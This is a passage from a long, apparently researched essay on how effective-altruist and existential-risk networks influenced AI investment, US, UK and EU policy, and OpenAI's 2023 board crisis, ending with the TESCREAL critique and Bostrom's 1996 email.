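Technology shares fell again in the autumn. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a broad decline on 20 November took Anthropic's newly listed stock down to about $85. The fund has not published results for October or November. It had stopped borrowing by then, so falling prices could no longer force it to sell in the same way. *Nicht schon wieder* (Klotter, 2026) reported in November that the fund had lost 92% in 2026 and had nine positions left. The 92% matches the fall in the American shareholdings the fund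 must disclose, most of which it had sold to Citadel, and does not measure the fund's return.

Aschenbrenner's gains and the crash are both little evidence about superintelligence. He had predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027, and the suppliers' shares he held rose because spending did grow enormously. That forecast could be right even if AI never threatened anyone. He lost money in July because he had borrowed too much, which would have exposed him to the same loss whether his forecast was right or wrong.

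The fund is also weak evidence that the networks steered investment in AI. When it bought listed shares, the money usually went to the previous owner, not the company. Its purchases may have pushed up share prices and helped those companies raise capital, especially as other investors copied its disclosed holdings. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft were spending heavily on data centres before the fund opened. Aschenbrenner's essay probably had more influence than his trades, because people in Silicon Valley and Washington read it as a guide to what was coming.

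Aschenbrenner remains confident. In a letter to investors dated 24 November, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and expected most of today's companies to lose their value before then, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). He promised never again to risk the fund's survival, "even if we are totally wrong", and said he was hiring a chief risk officer. He is now betting on robots and Anthropic, and against Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. His wife, Avital Balwit, who worked with him at the Future Fund, is Amodei's chief of staff.

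## Advisers, open letters and summits in government, 2019–2024

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to open a think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence services' research agency. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and moved in 2022 to RAND, a think tank that works mostly for the federal government. He also became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

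### Money for think tanks

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected officials to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the details of their response could matter a great deal. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that racing for it would make accidents and arms races more likely. One of its worries about the grant was that CSET might bring on heavy regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI.

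Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, and by 2025 it employed over 50 people. It also had a much smaller mainstream supporter, the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

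RAND received less, in three grants. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists $5.5 million in April 2023 under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy lists $10.5 million that October under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and a further $2.5 million under *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. Matheny could spend all three grants as he saw fit, and he used part of the money to train policy staff. A donor who gives this way has little say over any particular paper, so it relies on picking someone whose judgement it already trusts.

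### How a Horizon fellowship works

Open Philanthropy also paid people to work inside government. It published the names, backgrounds and hosts of its first 15 fellows, who started in summer 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Three had worked for research groups concerned with existential risk or the far future, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Others had quite different interests. One had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, and another studied algorithmic fairness.

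Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had worked at CSET, ran the programme and then turned it into an independent charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He described how it places fellows in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon picks the fellows and trains them part-time for about ten weeks. Fellows and possible hosts then interview each other, and either can decline. Once they agree, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work, so a fellow in a senator's office can research questions, write memos and help with bills as other staff do. Fellows have audited AI tools for fairness and studied Russian biotechnology, and one helped run a government programme that sent out free COVID tests.

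In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. For the 2027 class the standard salary is $130,000, and a new grade of senior fellow earns at least $190,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows earn $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Placements last six months for juniors and a year for everyone else, and fellows may get a second term.

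The programme has grown. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 in 2026, according to its January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Over 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. In Congress, nine fellows have worked for Republicans and six for Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

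Open Philanthropy spent almost $3 million on Horizon's first class, and Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon has other donors and takes no policy positions. It says it refuses money from anyone who wants a particular policy in return.

### Politico's investigation and the argument over disclosure

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was preparing AI legislation with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of these three colleagues had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that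 these fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write laws about itself. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, but it had given OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic.

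Open Philanthropy's website published the first fellows' names and hosts, so Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert. But a lobbyist or citizen meeting a senator's adviser would not necessarily have known who paid the adviser.

Horizon's defenders reply that Congress badly needs the help. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that when Moran, a Republican, advertised the post in October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Horizon's defenders can also point out that the practice is ordinary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover such salaries. TechCongress, a separate programme, sent 15 technologists to Congress in 2026 as its sixteenth group, according to its list *Where They're Serving*. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal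 lobbying in 2022, more than twenty times the cost of Open Philanthropy's first class, though they lobbied on much besides AI.

The appeal to ordinary practice is weak because people object to the other cases too. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, criticised the foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for indirectly paying staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was investing in AI. The reply about expertise is better, but it does not address selection. A programme that never tells its fellows what to think can still affect policy through the people it admits. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, and some fellows have published essays against the case for extinction risk. Zwetsloot himself said that fellowships were no long-term solution and that government needed its own permanent experts.

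In a plan published in May 2024, Schumer's group asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and proposed few binding rules. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing scheme. If the fellows were there to get strict laws on catastrophic risk, they failed in those years.

### Two open letters

The networks also appealed to the public. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the first to sign. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports more than 30,000 signatures. Researchers who study AI's existing harms complained that the letter gave too much attention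 to speculative ones. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

No laboratory paused, and Musk had founded a new one, xAI, that same month. But the letter made newspapers and politicians discuss whether AI development should slow down, which hardly any of them had done before.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit partly funded by Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause or any other policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual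 speech to the European Parliament.

The statement changed what a politician could say without embarrassment. It is harder to find a law that depended on it.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training text, so a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just reach it:

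6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26.

Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that computing power. In July 2023, researchers from OpenAI, GovAI (a think tank close to the networks) and other organisations had suggested the same figure as an example of a possible threshold for regulation.

RAND's role is unusually well documented, though mostly by its critics. In a letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a second Politico investigation, which found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to the Senate six weeks earlier. RAND said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny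 had "no role" in crafting the order. Yet Matheny had told his staff that RAND's analyses "informed" a key executive action due the following week. The spokesperson's statement and Matheny's could both be true if his colleagues did the drafting.

Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's trust when Biden signed the order, and he stepped down in December 2023. He had no financial stake, but he was helping to oversee a firm that section 4 of the order would regulate while his think tank advised on that section. This is a better example of a conflict of interest than anything in the fellowship programme.

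Biden would almost certainly have issued some order without RAND. ChatGPT had alarmed politicians of both parties, and in July seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and share information about risks. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* repeats the Brookings Institution's finding that the order was the longest ever written, and much of it dealt with discrimination, jobs, privacy and immigration. The duty to report on the largest models is the part that RAND most plausibly shaped.

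### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered very fast chips that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, as training large models requires. Nvidia cut the connection speed of one chip to 400 gigabytes a second and kept selling it to China until the government tightened the rule a year later.

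Ben Buchanan, one of the policy's main architects, came from CSET. Matheny hired him at the White House under the 1970 law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university monthly, so taxpayers bore the cost, not Open Philanthropy. The newspaper stresses that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which later lobbied to keep the controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

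Hostility to China explains the October 2022 chip controls much more simply than the suggestion that they served Anthropic, which had not yet released a product. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, and both parties wanted to go further. CSET's people probably influenced which chips the rule covered and how it worked.

Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it feared that Washington was too keen on technological superiority, yet the controls, the best-known policy that a CSET alumnus helped to design, were meant to preserve that superiority. Some people in the networks favour the controls for a different reason, hoping to keep powerful AI away from a government they think would be careless with it. Horizon fellows later worked on the controls in a House committee and at the agency that enforces them.

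### Bletchley and the British institute

Rishi Sunak's government published a plan in March 2023 to regulate AI lightly and create no new regulator. On 24 May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei visited Sunak in Downing Street. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) begins with this meeting. *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reprints the official account, according to which they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later. It must have made the subject look more urgent, but it cannot have introduced Sunak to the idea. In June he announced a summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as panicking.

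Sunak also set up a taskforce with £100 million to study the most capable models. Its head was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to "God-like AI". Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board with the director of one of Britain's intelligence agencies, and the Center for AI Safety was an early partner. In September Politico reported that effective altruists and people close to them had helped turn Sunak's attention to the risk of catastrophe. The personal ties were real, but Sunak also had advice from three chief executives and wanted to make Britain important in technology after Brexit.

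*Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill) credited the prime minister with trying to lead, but noted complaints about a narrow guest list and too much talk of doom. The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Companies agreed to give governments early access to their models, although *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) found the details thin. Sunak said the agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

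*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Bletchley was unusual in taking seriously the possibility that the companies would succeed in building AGI. Sunak could easily have held a technology summit about jobs or investment instead. His choice of subject, and an institute staffed to test for dangerous abilities, make this the clearest success of the four. However, the company heads had at least as much access to Sunak as the charities did, and by 2023 they were making much the same argument.

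### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. Software that sorted job applications faced strict rules, but a general-purpose model that could do this and many other tasks did not fit the scheme. From 2021, the Future of Life Institute's staff in Brussels argued that the law should cover such models directly, though few legislators were interested at the time.

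After ChatGPT changed European lawmakers' minds, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act publicly answered the pause letter in April 2023. They considered some of its claims alarmist, but promised rules for very powerful AI and called for an international summit. Their reply is about as direct a link between an open letter and a law as one could expect.

But critics of the networks also wanted the law to cover general-purpose models. The same month, AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru signed a paper calling for this, because they wanted developers, not just customers, to be held responsible for biased or harmful systems. Authors and musicians wanted to know whether companies had trained models on their work. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and tried in November to replace them with voluntary codes, partly to protect start-ups such as the French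 company Mistral.

In December 2023 the negotiators settled on two levels of obligation. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report accidents. The law presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. By the usual estimates, this included GPT-4. The preamble lists problems of "control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks, language taken from the safety field. The networks were probably not decisive in getting general-purpose models covered, since so many others wanted that by 2023, but they had more influence on the stricter level.

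European critics think the networks are still too strong. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, argues in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

### What survived

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Two RAND researchers had warned nine months earlier that a new president could overturn it, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. The revocation ended the duty to report test results, though California's and New York's AI bills also used the order's 10^26 threshold. Trump's administration also withdrew a wider chip rule from Biden's last days in office and later let Nvidia sell China some chips that the earlier controls had blocked.

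In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The change hurt the existential-risk networks less than it hurt researchers who study present harms. The institute kept testing advanced models, and that July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

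The European rules have lasted best, which is unsurprising because undoing them would require the agreement of the European Parliament and most national governments. Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow them since August 2025. Voluntary promises also did better than their critics expected. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their models, and many have since submitted reports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

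Funding for advisers kept growing after the order ended. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, appointed Caleb Watney as head of public policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). New grantmakers on his team will allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. GovAI (2026) announced in November that it had opened a permanent office in Washington, where it hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens.

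## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, 2023

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Sam Altman attended the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's directors dismissed him as chief executive. He returned within five days. Sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit suggests that the directors acted mainly because they had stopped believing what Altman told them. Two of them also had close ties to the existential-risk networks, and a popular account is that effective altruists removed him because they feared what OpenAI was building.

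### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but donations did not cover the cost of training large models. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors. The company capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a duty to make AGI benefit humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but could not elect any directors. The company warned investors in its terms that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so.

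A majority of directors could remove another director without notice or a formal meeting. In early 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left by the summer, which reduced the majority to four of six. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

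The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so the four who voted for dismissal all had to agree. Helen Toner had the strongest ties to effective altruism. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, the main funder of her employer, CSET, and joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had served on the board of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures.

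Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, but he was not known as an effective altruist. Sutskever was not known as one either, although he took the danger of superintelligence seriously and helped lead a team working on how to control it.

### Five days in November

The directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call that Friday, minutes before they told the public. OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures.

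On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Executives warned the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer alarmed people, although OpenAI's charter had promised to stop competing with a safer project if one came close to AGI first.

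That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it. He recalled Toner as its strongest supporter but did not know which side had approached the other. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati wanted to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research team there, and offered to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

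By the end of Monday, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said at the trial that he had wanted to save the company from destruction. The letter is poor evidence of what employees thought about safety, partly because many of them had shares to sell. According to a report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

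Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

### Why the directors acted

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). In a 2024 podcast, she also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. McCauley spoke of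 "buckets of concerns", including lies and repeated crises (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

People without ties to effective altruism made similar complaints. Zilis said the entire board had objected strongly to not being told about ChatGPT before its release. She has four children with Musk, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. Murati is a better witness because she had wanted Altman reinstated. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

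The directors had not investigated these complaints thoroughly. At their request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with several of the people it named. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The secrecy may have made the vote possible, but it left employees and investors without an explanation they could believe.

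Toner may have been close to losing her board seat. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safeguards and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman complained to her about the paper because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever also thought it was close to inappropriate, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. If Altman had replaced her with an ally, his critics would have had three of the six votes, one short of the majority needed to dismiss him.

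Some of the complaints about candour did concern safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and that Altman had told OpenAI's directors GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review (Local News Matters, 2026). If he was wrong and knew it, he misled them about a safety procedure. But Sutskever, whose memo accused Altman of lying about the matter, admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. The model was also an update of one already on sale, so the dispute was mainly about whether the directors could rely on OpenAI's procedures, a concern that did not depend on believing GPT-4 Turbo posed an existential risk.

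Fear of catastrophe probably made the directors less willing to tolerate such behaviour, since people who expect OpenAI to build the most dangerous technology in history have more reason to dismiss an unreliable chief executive. McCauley said the board doubted its control of the company at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE.

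Two other sources say the directors were not reacting to a particular danger. Shear wrote during the crisis that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, in March 2024. A finding that safety was not the problem suited the company, and Zilis testified that her main concern was that, in her view, the law firm had not told the public what really happened. But Toner, who had no reason to protect Altman, also described a loss of trust.

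According to a rumour at the time, the board dismissed Altman over a secret breakthrough called Q*, a system that could reportedly solve school mathematics problems. This is hard to reconcile with Toner's account or with Sutskever's, since Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year.

The trial provides limited evidence about fear of extinction because witnesses had little reason to bring it up. When Musk's lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as an expert witness, the judge answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the case. Shear's statement and WilmerHale's findings do not have this limitation because both predate the trial.

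The popular account is right that the networks supplied two of the four necessary votes, but it gets the main motive wrong. It also leaves out Sutskever, who shared his concerns with Toner first, and Murati, who supplied most of the evidence. It is much harder to say whether two directors without ties to effective altruism would have voted the same way. Zilis had similar complaints about Altman but sent him a message of support after his dismissal.

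### What investors and founders concluded

Some investors blamed the directors' ideology. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, called effective altruism their "religion" and said that misapplying it could have delayed the benefits of AI. The week also showed that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff can follow him to a richer company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis testified that she found this "terrifying".

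Microsoft received a non-voting seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. Altman returned to the board in March 2024 with three new directors. One had run a large foundation, another a grocery delivery company and the third a corporate legal department. Campbell worried that the directors appointed after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and the team Sutskever had helped lead.

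Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He said in his deposition that the person in charge of AGI would most likely be very good at gaining power, and that choosing that person would be like choosing between politicians. Toner and McCauley concluded that companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, and called for government regulation in an article in *The Economist*. Anthropic kept its trust, which also lets people with no shares choose directors.

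### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Former employees objected, and the proposal had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

OpenAI completed a different plan on 28 October 2025, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The plan removed the limits on investors' profits, so the foundation gave up its claim to all profits above those limits in return for a fixed stake. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the agreement with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission when they decide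 on safety, and a foundation committee can stop the release of a model.

The foundation could therefore still have Altman dismissed, but its board was less independent than the one that had dismissed him. When the new structure took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman, and D'Angelo was the only one left of the four who had voted him out.

New investors have since reduced the foundation's share to about 22.5%. At the valuation of $852 billion reported during the trial, that gives

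0.225 × $852 billion ≈ $192 billion,

close to the $200 billion that OpenAI's lawyer cited in court. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. The lawyer asked him what part of its mission OpenAI could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. That the foundation is extremely rich does not settle whether it got a fair exchange.

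The crisis probably made investors keener on conventional shareholder rights, but OpenAI's need for money would have pushed it to restructure anyway. In 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a way of enriching themselves. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

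The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His appeal will be difficult because the deadline for suing depends on facts, which appeals courts rarely reconsider. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

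## The claim that these movements share eugenic and utopian roots

Vinod Khosla called effective altruism the "religion" of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres went further in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, arguing that people who want AI stopped and people who want it sooner share one secular faith. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost a job at Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who was a longtermist until about 2019.

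Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2010 manifesto, Ben Goertzel set out modern cosmism, the belief that people will merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through space.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument that the seven ideologies share members and a history that goes back to twentieth-century eugenics. According to this argument, they promise a technological utopia, that promise drives the effort to build AGI, and the effort harms people now. One can accept some of these claims without the others.

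### Shared people

The overlap in membership is the best-documented part of the claim. Several leading figures had written to the extropian mailing list. Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, adds that Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that Dario Amodei was an early effective altruist. Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, was previously a researcher at Bostrom's institute. While there, she published a defence of longtermism, to which Torres replied line by line in *A Harmful Idea*.

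People who belong to more than one of these movements do not necessarily hold all seven beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

Torres has narrowed the definition of a "TESCREAList". *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in 2023, applied the term to anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, which would include a LessWrong reader who gives to malaria charities. Torres now also requires a belief that people ought to create a posthuman species, either by transforming themselves or by building successors, though Gebru may not agree. The new definition is much better, but it leaves out many people who work on existential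 risk, including those who do so simply because they don't want to die.

### From Huxley to embryo selection

Eugenics began with Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. Governments later imposed eugenics by force, and California alone sterilised about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in a second wave of eugenics that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within one generation.

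They link the two waves mainly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Huxley hoped that humanity would soon be "on the threshold of a new kind of existence". In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres compares this hope with Toby Ord's view that keeping humanity as it is forever might waste most of its potential.

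The extropians' programme resembles Huxley's, but this does not show that they got it from him. They wanted to abolish nearly all government, and forced sterilisation requires a government. Huxley decided in the 1930s that eugenicists should reject racism.

Later writings on intelligence are stronger evidence. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species became "less brainy but more fertile". He played the danger down because genetic change is so slow that other developments would overtake it. But he and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote in 2017 that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many modern societies, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of those papers reported that nonwhite people had more children and lower test scores.

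In 2014 Bostrom co-wrote a paper on embryo selection. Parents or doctors would choose the embryos with the most genetic markers for high intelligence, grow new embryos from their stem cells and choose again. Bostrom and his co-author suggested that ten rounds might add up to 130 IQ points. That is nearly nine standard deviations, far beyond what an IQ test can measure, so the figure is speculative.

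Torres also cites a chapter by Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu that took data on IQ, crime and poverty from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein. Scott Alexander has argued on his blog that "dysgenics is real", but slow. Torres accepts that some effective altruists and longtermists hold no such views, but says that influential members of these movements express or tolerate them.

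### Bostrom's email and apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, wrote to the extropian list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. The discussion was about offensive ways of communicating, and he used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the sentence.

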